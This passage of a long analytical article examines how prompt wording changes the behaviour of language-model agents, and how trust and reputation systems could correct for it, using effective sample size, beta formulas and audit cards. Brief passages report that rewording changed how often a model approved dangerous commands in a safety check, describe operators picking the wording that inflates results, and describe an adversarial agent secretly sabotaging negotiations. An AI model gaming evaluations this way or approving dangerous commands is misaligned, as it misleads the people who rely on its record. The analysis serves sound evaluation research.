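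Sadrieh trained four base models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others, with new tasks and new templates. The main measure was how much the score on one question varied across templates, counting only questions the model solved under at least one template. On Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3-0.6B, the new methods roughly halved this variance compared with the other training methods. They lowered accuracy somewhat on the Llama model but not on the Qwen model.

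The advantage disappeared on the two models with 8 billion parameters. Retraining them in full would have taken too much compute, so Sadrieh trained only a small set of added parameters, and he attributes the lost advantage more to this shortcut than to the models' size. The penalty for inconsistent outputs gave the best results on Llama 3.1 8B but did badly on both Qwen models. On both Llama models, it made outputs more consistent on the training tasks but not on new ones.

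The gap between the best and worst whole templates also remained large across the training methods, ranging from 34% of average performance on Llama 3.1 8B to 57% on Llama 3.2 1B. No template was best for every question. By Sadrieh's measure, about 54% of the variation on individual questions came from particular pairings of question and template, so an operator can't solve the problem by finding one good template.

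### Steadier choices or steadier averages

Taking a majority vote across several wordings does not change the model, so each separate answer remains as sensitive to wording as before. Suppose an agent accepts an order under 80% of possible wordings. If the software draws five wordings at random and takes the majority answer, the agent accepts 94% of the time. If it accepts under 51% of wordings, the majority accepts about 52% of the time, so the outcome is still almost as unpredictable. If it accepts under only 20%, voting lowers the figure to 6%, which makes the agent more consistent but does not help a buyer who needed the order accepted.

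This also explains most of the errors that became more consistent when Ok and colleagues combined answers from different option orders. In nine out of ten of those cases, the wrong option was already the model's most frequent choice.

Training can, at least in principle, change the underlying choice by widening the gap between the leading options, but the steadier choice may still be wrong. Sadrieh examined six questions on which ordinary training on mixed wordings had left Llama 3.2 1B especially inconsistent. After Prompt-TIES, the model gave the same answer under every template on four of them, and on one of those it was wrong every time. This would still register as an improvement on the thesis's main measure, because the average excludes questions the model never solves.

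An evaluator can tell the two kinds of remedy apart by switching off any voting or calibration and testing one wording at a time. If the answers vary with the wording again, the consistency came from the software around the model, and an operator that removes the voting to save money will lose it.

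## How much a record under one wording says about another

Suppose a supplier agent has kept 90 of its 100 delivery promises to a buyer whose software always sends the same message. That buyer can use the record to predict how the agent will handle the next identical order. A new buyer who words orders differently may want to use it too.

The new buyer needs to estimate a success rate that nobody has observed. The record is still some evidence, because an agent that is reliable under one wording is more likely to be reliable under another. The more the agent's success rate varies between wordings, the weaker that evidence is.

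The new buyer also has to ask about a particular set of wordings. "Any other wording" is too broad, because someone who searches for long enough may find a phrasing that makes almost any agent fail. It is more useful to ask how the agent will act under a wording drawn at random from those likely to occur, with common wordings drawn more often than rare ones.

### Splitting a score by its sources

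Examiners have long had a similar problem, because an essay's mark depends on the marker and the question as well as the essay itself. In 1972 the psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues set out generalizability theory, a method for splitting the variance of such scores by source and estimating how well a score would generalize to other conditions.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) explains how to apply the theory to scores that language models give. The analyst decides what the scores should distinguish, such as essays or suppliers, and which conditions would be equally acceptable. The analyst then varies those conditions in an experiment and estimates how much variance each one causes. A formula uses these estimates to predict how dependable an average score would be with more or fewer prompts, models or runs.

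Kishore treats a paraphrase of marking instructions as a different test if it adds a criterion. A message hinting that the buyer doesn't mind a late delivery is likewise a different request, so the trustor should leave it out of the set.

Kishore's worked example shows how a record can look more dependable than it is, though its scores are simulated and so aren't evidence about any real model. Three models score 120 written requests by language learners, five times under each of four wordings of the same marking instructions. Repeated runs agree closely, with a coefficient between 0.91 and 0.94 for every pairing of model and prompt, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But a single score has a generalizability coefficient, which measures how well the ranking of the requests would hold up under another acceptable prompt and model, of only 0.74. Running the same prompt five times raises it to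 0.78, while four calls spread over two prompts and two models raise it to 0.88.

Repeating a prompt helps so little because a prompt that favours some requests favours them in every run. Agreement between runs therefore generalises only to what Kishore calls "a universe containing only this prompt and model".

What counts as error also depends on the decision. Any shift due to wording matters to a buyer who wants to know whether a supplier keeps at least 90% of its promises. A buyer who only wants to know which of two suppliers is better can ignore a shift that affects both equally. Such shifts may be rare, since Sclar and colleagues found that a format that helped one model was only slightly more likely than chance to help another.

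### Effective sample size

Promises are either kept or broken, so they need only a simple version of this split. Write 1 for a kept promise and 0 for a broken one, and let p be the average rate of good conduct over the wordings likely to occur. The variance of a single outcome is p(1 − p), and it has two parts:

p(1 − p) = between-wording variance + average variance within a wording

Rho is the share that comes from differences between wordings:

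rho = between-wording variance / p(1 − p)

Rho is 0 if wording has no effect on the success rate, and 1 if the agent always keeps its promises under some wordings and never does under others. An agent that keeps 99.5% of its promises under half of all wordings and 80.5% under the other half falls in between. Its average is 90%, so p(1 − p) is 0.09. Each rate is 0.095 from the average, so the between-wording variance is 0.095², or about 0.009, and rho is about 0.009/0.09, or 0.1.

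If the trustor has m records under one randomly chosen wording, the variance of their average is

p(1 − p) × (rho + (1 − rho) / m)

More records shrink the second term in the bracket but leave the first as it was. Now suppose that the trustor has N records in total, spread evenly so that there are m under each of N/m wordings. Averaging over the wordings divides the variance by N/m, which gives

p(1 − p) × (1 + (m − 1) × rho) / N

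The average of n fully independent observations would have a variance of p(1 − p)/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

n = N / (1 + (m − 1) × rho)

Survey statisticians make the same correction when they interview many people in a few villages, because neighbours tend to give similar answers. The table shows how many independent records 100 records are equivalent to for different values of rho.

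| Rho | 100 under one wording | 10 under each of 10 wordings | 1 under each of 100 wordings | Ceiling for one wording (1/rho) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 91 | 99 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 53 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 18 | 100 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1 |

A record under one wording never counts as more than 1/rho independent observations, however long it gets. With a rho of 0.1, the first 100 results count as about 9.2 independent observations, and another 9,900 under the same wording would add less than one more.

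### Correcting the beta formula

The beta formula can use the effective sample size if the counts are scaled down to add up to it. With a rho of 0.1 and a single wording, the supplier's 90 kept promises and 10 broken ones count as about 8.3 and 0.9. The expected reliability is then (8.3 + 1) / (9.2 + 2), or about 0.83.

| How the trustor treats the 100 records | Expected reliability | Standard deviation |
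|---|---|---|
| As independent | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| As 100 under one wording, rho 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.11 |
| As 10 under each of 10 wordings, rho 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.04 |

The estimate falls to 0.83 because the formula's imaginary success and failure weigh more against a smaller record. The drop isn't a sign that the agent behaves worse under other wordings. A trustor with good reason to expect about 90% success from agents of this kind could start from that figure instead of 1/2. If the trustor gave that expectation the same weight as the two imaginary outcomes, the estimate would stay at 0.90, but the standard deviation would still be nearly 0.09.

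Scaling the counts is a shortcut, but it is close enough in this case. A fuller calculation, which treats the success rates under different wordings as draws from a beta distribution, gives about 0.82 with a standard deviation of about 0.10.

The 0.11 is the standard deviation for the agent's average over all likely wordings. A buyer who plans to use one new wording for a whole year also faces the risk that that wording is a bad one, which raises the standard deviation to about 0.16. A buyer who will place a single order needs only the 0.83.

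Skipping the correction hurts trustors with long records the most. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, simulated tests that used one prompt, one temperature and one model as judge. The usual 95% confidence interval, which ignores all three choices, contained the true average 45% of the time with 20 test items but only 5% of the time with 2,000, because the interval had narrowed around the wrong number. Messing set the three effects to similar sizes to make the pattern clear, so the percentages aren't typical.

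### A share of 2.7% and a share of one half

Published estimates of how much wording matters can look contradictory. In the November 2026 version of the paper, Messing reports that prompt terms explain 2.7% of the variance of an estimated MMLU score, with accuracy ranging only from 83.9% to 85.3% over four prompt variants. But in Brittlebench, Romanou and colleagues attribute up to about half of the variance to prompt changes, and over half for MMLU.

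Brittlebench reports a share of the variance in single answers, while Messing reports a share of the variance in an average over many questions, where flips in opposite directions mostly cancel out.

Suppose a model answers 80% of 1,000 questions correctly, and half of the variance in a single answer comes from wording. That variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so wording contributes 0.08. If wording affects each question independently, the variance in the average score due to wording is 0.08 / 1,000, a standard deviation of about 0.9 percentage points. Wording therefore hardly affects the score, even though it accounts for half of the variance in single answers.

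Messing's formula shows which effects cancel. For one model at a fixed temperature, and leaving out some smaller terms, the variance of the estimated average is

question variance / N + prompt variance / V + question-by-prompt variance / (N × V) + run variance / (N × V × R)

Here N is the number of questions, V the number of prompts and R the number of runs of each question with each prompt. The question-by-prompt term covers wordings that make particular questions easier or harder, and it shrinks as questions are added. The prompt term covers wordings that raise or lower the overall score, and it shrinks only as prompts are added.

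For the same reason, an effect that explains little of the variance of single answers can explain most of the variance of a score. The April 2026 version of Messing's paper splits the variance of single answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek Chat v3.1. The models answered 200 MMLU questions under five prompts and three temperatures, eight times each. Overall shifts between prompts, including shifts in only one of the models, made up about 2% of the variance, and Messing calls prompt sensitivity negligible. But if we put these estimates into the formula for one model, one prompt and 200 questions, the prompt accounts for about 80% of the variance of the score, because averaging over the questions divides the other 98% of the single-answer variance by 200 but does not reduce the 2%.

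One wording seems to account for much of the difference between that 80% and the 2.7%. The November analysis excludes a fifth prompt variant, and according to a footnote, including it would raise the share from 2.7% to 70%. If a prompt only made correct answers hard for a program to read, someone measuring knowledge should exclude it, but a trustor whose own software reads the replies should include it.

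The two studies also differ on single answers, though by less than it first appears. In Messing's April figures, between about 10% and 30% of the variance could come from the prompt. The range is wide because the analysis has no separate term for a wording that flips a question in only one of the three models, so those flips count as run-to-run variation. Brittlebench's share also includes run-to-run variation, and its prompt changes included heavy typos. Messing mostly used rephrasings by Claude Opus 4.6 and warns that these may understate the effect of wordings that people would write.

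Flips on single orders also mostly cancel out in a record of 100 different orders, but not in a record of one standing order carried out 100 times. If an agent always responds to the same prompt in the same way, rho is 1 for that order, and its 100 kept promises count as one observation.

### Rough estimates of the ceiling

The rho of 0.1 was an illustration. Published success rates allow rough estimates of the ceiling, 1/rho, for a few real cases, though none of the papers includes this calculation.

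Messing's four variants averaged roughly 84.6% accuracy, so p(1 − p) is about 0.13. Their accuracies span 1.4 percentage points, so the variance is between about 0.000025 and 0.000065, depending on where the middle two lie and whether we divide by four or three. Dividing 0.13 by these variances gives a ceiling of some 2,000 to 5,000 effective observations. If the ceiling is 2,000, 100 answers under one prompt count as 95 effective observations.

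The result is very different for cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of rounds when Ye and colleagues' persona was written as prose, 23.0% when it was written as bullets and 97.0% when it was written as a table. The average is 72.7%, so p(1 − p) is about 0.20. The variance of the three rates is 0.12 with a divisor of three, or 0.19 with a divisor of two. Rho is therefore between about 0.6 and 0.9, and the ceiling is one or two observations.

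Qwen3-8B's approval of dangerous commands, in the safety check that Hu and Ramachandran reworded, falls in between.

| Behaviour | Wordings | Range of rates | Rho | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy | 4 | 83.9% to 85.3% | 0.0002 to 0.0005 | 2,000 to 5,000 |
| Qwen3-8B approving dangerous commands | 4 | 22.2% to 52.5% | 0.05 to 0.13 | 8 to 20 |
| GPT-5.2 cooperating | 3 | 23.0% to 98.2% | 0.6 to 0.9 | 1 to 2 |

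Small changes of wording hardly matter for a model's average exam score, if the MMLU estimate is right, but they do matter when someone uses GPT-5.2's cooperation under the prose persona to predict its behaviour in other formats. After the correction, the 98.2% cooperation rate under that persona gives an expected reliability of about 0.7, however many games they have watched. This is close to the actual average over the three formats, but the match is mostly luck because the standard deviation is above 0.2.

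Each ceiling applies to one behaviour under one set of wordings, so a trustor can't use a single value of rho for everything a model does. The gap between GPT-5.2's prose and table personas was also far wider when it played simple programs than when it played copies of itself, so a ceiling based on games between copies could be wrong for a trustee that deals with someone else.

### How uncertain the ceilings are

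Three or four wordings are far too few to estimate rho well. If success rates were normally distributed across wordings, a 95% interval for the between-wording variance based on four wordings would run from about a third of the estimate to 14 times the estimate. In Kishore's simulated example with four prompts, the estimated variance between prompts was 0.053, with a similarly wide interval of 0.016 to 0.996.

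Messing's fifth variant shows how much one added wording can change such an estimate. The April version, which counted all five prompts, implies a rho of about 0.02 for a single model and therefore a ceiling of about 50 instead of thousands. The ceiling for the four milder wordings could also be higher than 5,000, because flips on single questions don't cancel completely over only 200 questions, and some of the 1.4-point range may therefore not reflect an overall shift.

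For GPT-5.2, the rounds of a game also depend on one another, so ten rounds carry much less information than ten separate decisions. Under the bulleted persona, cooperation varied so much from game to game that each game counted as only about one and a half independent rounds, and the 30 games as roughly 40 observations instead of several hundred. This makes the 23.0% less certain, but the record is still of little use. Even if the gap between prose and bullets were 62 points, the bottom of its 95% interval, the ceiling would still be only one or two.

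Promises an agent makes in one conversation depend on one another in the same way, so the trustor should treat each conversation as a separate cluster.

The most serious problem is probably that these wordings are not a random sample of the ones used in practice. Researchers chose the three persona formats to test whether format matters, and the formats may not resemble what operators write. The relevant rho could be much lower than 0.6 if nearly all operators use prose, or about as high as the table suggests if half of them use bullets.

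The formula also fails if someone chooses the wording after seeing the results. Messing points out that a developer who tries many configurations and reports the best one will overstate its model's ability, and cites evidence that Meta tested 27 private variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published only the best score. An operator could do the same with the wording of its agent's instructions. Suppose its agent keeps 80% of its promises on average and rho is 0.1. Under the best of ten wordings, it would typically keep about 95%. References from buyers who dealt with that version would be honest, but the correction would still overrate the agent, because it is valid only if the wording in the record is a random draw.

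### Errors in the record itself

A trustor can easily check a delivery date, but it may use a language model to judge whether a reply was honest or safe. The judge's errors then become part of the trustor's record. In the April version of Messing's paper, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 classified 141 responses from other models as safe or unsafe. Disagreement between the judges about particular responses accounted for 44% of the variance, and the wording of the judges' instructions accounted for much less. Using one judge instead of three would roughly double the variance of the estimated safety rate.

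Averaging over judges and wordings does not remove errors they share. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, used generalizability theory to study such errors. They had 16 models rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons, using several kinds of prompt, and compared the ratings with how much each teacher's pupils learned. The choice of model, prompt or both reliably explained only 15% of the error. The models agreed with one another more than with expert observers, and counting only unanimous ratings made the ratings match pupils' learning less well.

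A trustor that used such models to judge a trustee's conduct might find the same success rate under every wording. Rho would be close to 0 and the effective sample size would be large, but the record would mostly be a precise measure of the judges' shared opinion. In Kishore's example, all the simulated models are built to give extra marks for length. This shared error is visible only in a comparison with scores from human raters, not in the generalizability coefficients.

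## Collecting trust evidence that covers several wordings

A trustor could learn much more from the same number of interactions by varying the wording, if someone records which wording produced which outcome. FIRE ratings have no field for the wording, and some newer designs for AI agents also lack one.

### What each source of evidence would need

Direct experience is the easiest source to improve, because the trustor knows what it sent. It can store the exact text of each request with the outcome, the date and, if the supplier discloses it, the model version. The trustor still won't have the operator's instructions. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration*, propose that agents sign records of their own behaviour, including their input prompts, and submit them to a regulator. These records could in principle include the operator's instructions, although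 a signature only proves who submitted a record, not that it is true.

The trustor also has to decide how much detail to store about the outcome. In a second experiment by Ye and colleagues, 100 agents used a simulated social network, with their personas written as bullets or as prose. GPT-5.2 chose the same type of action (post, repost, reply or stay silent) in 99.7% of matched decisions, but the same person to respond to in only 55.1%. The real change in targets is smaller than the second figure implies, because decisions with no target counted as mismatches and some targets would probably have changed on a rerun with the same format. But prose raised the share of responses to people with different views by about 5 percentage points, a clear effect over 30 pairs of runs. Similarly, a trustor who records only "order accepted" would miss a change in which customers the supplier serves first.

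A trustor can also send reworded probes, such as small orders or requests for a quote, mainly to test new wordings. With a rho of 0.1, twenty probes in twenty different wordings carry about twice as much information as a hundred old records under one wording. The trustor has to weight the two sets by their effective sizes, which makes them equivalent to about 29 independent observations in total. Simply adding the counts reduces this to about 13, because the old wording dominates. A few probes should repeat the old wording, so that the trustor doesn't mistake a change in the agent over time for an effect of the new wording.

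Witnesses may have used wordings that the trustor has never tried. However, if ten witnesses use the same purchasing software, and it sends the same template for all of them, their records cover only one wording. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) proves a general version of this problem for estimates that share an error. As the number of sources grows, the pool becomes "confidently wrong" because its average converges to the wrong value while the calculated uncertainty keeps shrinking.

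Witnesses could each share a fingerprint of their prompt template, a short code computed from its text. Matching fingerprints would show that two witnesses used the same template, without revealing its contents. Near-copies would go undetected, because changing a single comma produces a completely different code.

Some systems deliberately limit the influence of witnesses. In *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026), second-hand reports can adjust a score but not outweigh first-hand evidence. This protects against false reports, but a trustor about to change its wording might learn more from an honest witness who already uses the new wording than from its own past interactions.

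An agent's role is weak evidence of how it will behave unless the trustor knows the operator's instructions. GPT-5.2 had the same role, a strategic player, in the games where it cooperated and in those where it mostly defected. FIRE's example of a role-based rule is to expect honesty from agents with the same owner. That rule is better supported because the owner can read both agents' instructions. For outsiders, an operator could publish a fingerprint of the instructions. Outsiders could then tell when the text had changed, and that their old records were about a different prompt, without learning what the instructions were.

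A certificate should state which wordings the tester used, how it chose them, how often it ran each one, and all the results. The method of choosing is especially important because an operator could otherwise report only the wording on which its agent did best. The test would be fairer if the operator finalized its instructions first and an outsider then drew the test requests at random from real buyers' messages.

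Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a proposed standard for registering AI agents on a public blockchain, could carry some of this information. In one draft, feedback consists of a score from 0 to 100, two optional tags and an optional file. There is no dedicated field for the prompt's wording, but a fingerprint of it would fit in a tag and the full text in the file. Ethereum also plans a registry of independent checks, in which a validator might rerun a job. Rerunning it with the same prompt would measure only run-to-run variation, so the validator would also have to reword the prompt.

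### Beta reputation in a repeated negotiation

In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, October 2026), five language-model agents negotiated over projects such as a permit scheme for freight depots and used the beta formula to rate one another. A deal settled five issues with four options each, so there were 1,024 possible deals. Each agent scored the options privately and had a minimum it would accept. A deal needed four of the five votes to pass.

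One party secretly wanted every negotiation to fail. In the main setting, two of the four honest parties were hard bargainers, and every game had eight to ten packages that all four could accept. The same parties played 20 games in a row, with up to 15 proposals in each, and the researchers repeated the series ten times. The agents carried only their trust scores from one game to the next.

After each game, every agent read the transcript and counted each other agent's good events, such as keeping a commitment, and bad events, such as withdrawing support without explanation. A program converted these counts into shares, so three good events and one bad one added 0.75 to the good evidence and 0.25 to the bad. It also multiplied all older evidence by 0.9. After a first game with these counts, trust would be (0.75 + 1) / (1 + 2), or about 0.58.

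This version suits evidence from a single wording better than the original formula. Each game counts as one observation, however many events it contains, and it is sensible to treat a conversation the same way when its parts depend on one another. The forgetting factor also keeps the total evidence below ten observations, the same ceiling that a rho of 0.1 would give. Sarker and colleagues chose the factor because it worked best for detecting the adversary, not to allow for changes of wording.

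The study focuses on two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, both with reasoning on. In the main setting, their agents gave the adversary a lower beta score than every honest party in 89.5% to 95.4% of assessments, compared with about 25% for guessing. For Grok without reasoning, the figure was only 74% to 82%. The scores were better for ranking agents than for judging one alone. Honest parties averaged between 0.75 and 0.80, while the adversary stayed between 0.42 and 0.51, close to the 0.5 that a stranger gets.

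Better estimates did not reliably produce more deals. In a second setting, with only one hard bargainer, Grok's agents agreed in 45.5% of games without trust scores and in 35.5% with beta scores. Adding instructions on how to use the beta scores raised agreement to 66.0%. Random scores with the same instructions gave no clear improvement over no scores, so the agents needed both informative scores and instructions. Gemini's agents benefited less, and in the main setting no form of trust clearly changed how often they agreed.

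Many games failed by one vote when a hard bargainer rejected an acceptable deal in the hope of better terms and the adversary rejected it too. In the main setting, this happened in about 90% of the failed Gemini games with trust scores and up to 48% of the Grok ones. The hard bargainer had usually identified the adversary, but it recognised in only 0.8% of cases that the adversary's rejection made its own vote decisive. An accurate trust score predicts what the other party will do, but the agent still has to work out its own best response.

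Sarker and colleagues didn't test any paraphrases. The projects and private scores changed from game to game, but the prompts followed fixed templates, and the added advice on using trust changed the meaning of the prompt. The detection rates therefore show that the beta formula can identify an adversary when the wording stays the same. The researchers could paraphrase every party's instructions after the tenth game and check whether the old scores still predict behaviour.

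A trustor's own instructions can affect its trust estimates. When Grok's agents chose their own criteria for trust and had advice on how to use trust, hard bargainers gave the adversary an average trust score of 0.56, while the other honest agents gave it 0.31. With the beta method, the gap between the two roles was at most 0.063 for any model. The beta method's shared definition of good and bad events seems to make the scores depend less on who does the scoring, but the same parties always held the same roles, so something else about those parties may have contributed.

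### One score or many

Several proposals would give an agent different scores for different contexts. *DART* (2026) keeps one long-term reputation score and a profile of the agent's skills. Hu and colleagues recognise that an agent's reliability can vary across prompts and contexts. Their proposed profiles combine measures such as completion rate and timeliness, and give recent behaviour more weight. The experiments by Hu and colleagues tested attack detection and speed, so they don't show whether the profiles predict behaviour.

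*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) goes further and gives each agent a separate "reputation card" for each type of work. In the paper's example, a client needs a security audit of software that handles $10 million. One agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with 92% success, but only ten security tasks, which automated scanners checked. Another has completed 50 debugging tasks and 30 security audits, with 85% success on the audits under expert review. A single score would probably favour the first agent, but AgentReputation ignores the debugging and favours the second. Chishti and colleagues have not tested the system, and its evidence record has no separate field for wording.

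Sorting an agent's records by prompt wording as well as type of work would leave very few in each category. Five types of work, four prompt formats and three versions of the operator's instructions make 60 categories, so a hundred records would average fewer than two per category. Many agents don't have a hundred records. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, counts about 200,000 registered agents and 194,000 pieces of feedback, or roughly one per agent. But with broader categories, a trustor may average records from prose prompts, under which an agent cooperates, with records from bulleted prompts, under which it doesn't.

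Software could form the categories automatically. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) groups prompts with similar meanings and gives each group one success probability. This separates topics well but probably not wordings, because two versions of the same request would tend to be put in the same group even if the model responds to them very differently. A trustor would do better to start from visible features such as format and template.

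### Borrowing from the overall average

Partial pooling is a compromise between one score and many. *PEBS* (2026), which applies it to the people who rate language models' answers, gives the standard formula:

estimate = w × category's own average + (1 − w) × overall average

w = variance between categories / (variance between categories + sampling variance of the category's average)

As a category gains records, its sampling variance shrinks, so its own average gets more weight. If the supplier agent keeps 90% of its promises overall and rho is 0.1, the variance between categories is 0.009, and the sampling variance of a category with n records is about 0.081/n. The weight w then simplifies to n / (n + 9).

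| Records in the category | Promises kept | Category's own average | Weight on own average | Partly pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None | 0 | 90% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 0.18 | 83% |
| 10 | 7 | 70% | 0.53 | 79% |
| 90 | 63 | 70% | 0.91 | 72% |

One broken promise out of two barely moves the estimate, while 27 broken promises out of 90 bring it close to the category's own average. The calculation uses the beta formula, but instead of adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, it adds 8.1 successes and 0.9 failures to reflect how the agent behaves elsewhere. It would add 99 imaginary outcomes if rho were 0.01, and less than one if rho were 0.6.

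In practice, the trustor has to estimate both rho and the overall average from the same records, and needs more than a few categories to do it well. A tutorial for Stan, a statistical modelling program, shows how to estimate them together for this kind of success-and-failure data. Trust models have used this idea before. Teacy, Jennings and colleagues (2008) reported in *A Hierarchical Bayesian Trust Model based on Reputation and Group Behaviour* that their model, which also learns from the behaviour of groups of agents, was up to twice as accurate as an existing one.

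Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, tested when sharing evidence helps, though across skills rather than wordings. They simulated 12 agents with four skills, gave each task to the agent with the highest estimated score, and measured how far that agent's true success rate fell short of the best agent's. When the agents were very different and each had only one record per skill, the average shortfall was 0.176 with a separate score for each skill and 0.107 when related skills shared evidence. Separate scores did just as well when there were plenty of records, and one score across all skills was enough when the agents were alike.

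The benefit of separate scores was smaller in real data. Across 14 agents on AppWorld, a test of everyday tasks in phone and computer apps, choosing the best agent for each app gave a success rate of 54.2%, compared with 48.8% for the best agent overall. Even this gain may be an overestimate, because the best agents were chosen and scored on the same results, with only about 24 tasks per app.

Xia and Wang also warn against borrowing for an agent with no direct evidence in a category, because its estimate then comes entirely from other work, which a dishonest operator could exploit. They recommend requiring at least one direct result first. By this rule, the trustor should not use the 90% in the top row of the table until it has sent at least one probe. One result is very little evidence, though, and a trustor with a lot at stake would want more.

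### An audit card for an agent

A certificate needs a format, and Ye and colleagues' Social Simulation Audit Card is a promising one. They designed it for scientific claims based on simulations, so using it for a single agent is an extension. The card has five steps, which might look like this for the supplier agent:

| Step | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| State the claim | The agent keeps at least 90% of its delivery promises |
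| List the changes and say which should matter | A tighter deadline may matter; bullets in place of prose should not |
| Fix the tests and the tolerance in advance | Ten checked wordings, 30 orders each, no wording more than 5 points below target |
| Report the results | The success rate and uncertainty for each wording |
| Limit the claim | Holds for this model, these instructions and orders in English |

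The accompanying checklist covers five kinds of change in presentation: the format, the order and authority of instructions, the phrasing, how the prompt presents earlier events, and the sequence of interactions. The card also lists what the tester left out, so a buyer would learn, for example, that the tester had not tried a long conversation.

A claim gets one of four verdicts. It is *robust* if it survives every tested change, *scope-limited* if it holds only under some conditions that ought to matter, *implementation-sensitive* if a change that should be irrelevant overturns it, and *inconclusive* if the tests were too few or too imprecise. Ye and colleagues judged the claim that GPT-5.2 cooperates stably to be implementation-sensitive, because of the persona format. They could not say whether the 6-point effect of the history's layout mattered, since that depends on the tolerance. An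 operator that set its tolerance after seeing the results could make almost any agent look robust.

The card doesn't stop an operator from testing only minor rewordings, so someone independent of the operator should choose the rewordings. The verdict no longer applies once the model or its instructions change.

### Is the extra work worthwhile?

Agents increasingly exchange messages through fixed interfaces, where an order is a set of labelled fields. This removes variation in the buyer's message and makes replies easier to read, but the operator's instructions and the conversation history can still vary. In Ye and colleagues' games, GPT-5.2 had to reply in a fixed data format, and its behaviour still changed with the persona. A fixed interface therefore makes most testing of different wordings unnecessary only if the operator also commits to a fixed prompt and announces any changes.

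A more serious problem is that probes use computing time and may have real effects, such as the delivery of chairs that were ordered only as a test. A trustor can avoid most of this by rotating a few checked wordings through orders it would place anyway. It can also match the effort to the risk, as Chishti and colleagues propose for verification in general. However, neither method will reliably find a rare problem. If an agent fails with 5% of wordings, a test of twenty random wordings has a 36% chance of missing all of them, and it takes about sixty to bring this chance below 5%. Probes can therefore find large and common effects with little effort, but for expensive or irreversible actions the trustor will also need safeguards that work when the agent fails.

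For low-stakes work, an average score is enough for a single order or for many orders in varied wordings, but not for a thousand orders sent from one template. If the agent keeps 99.5% of its promises under some wordings and 80.5% under others, the buyer will see about 5 failures or about 195, depending on the template. The buyer could usually find out which rate applies by testing a template a few times before settling on it.
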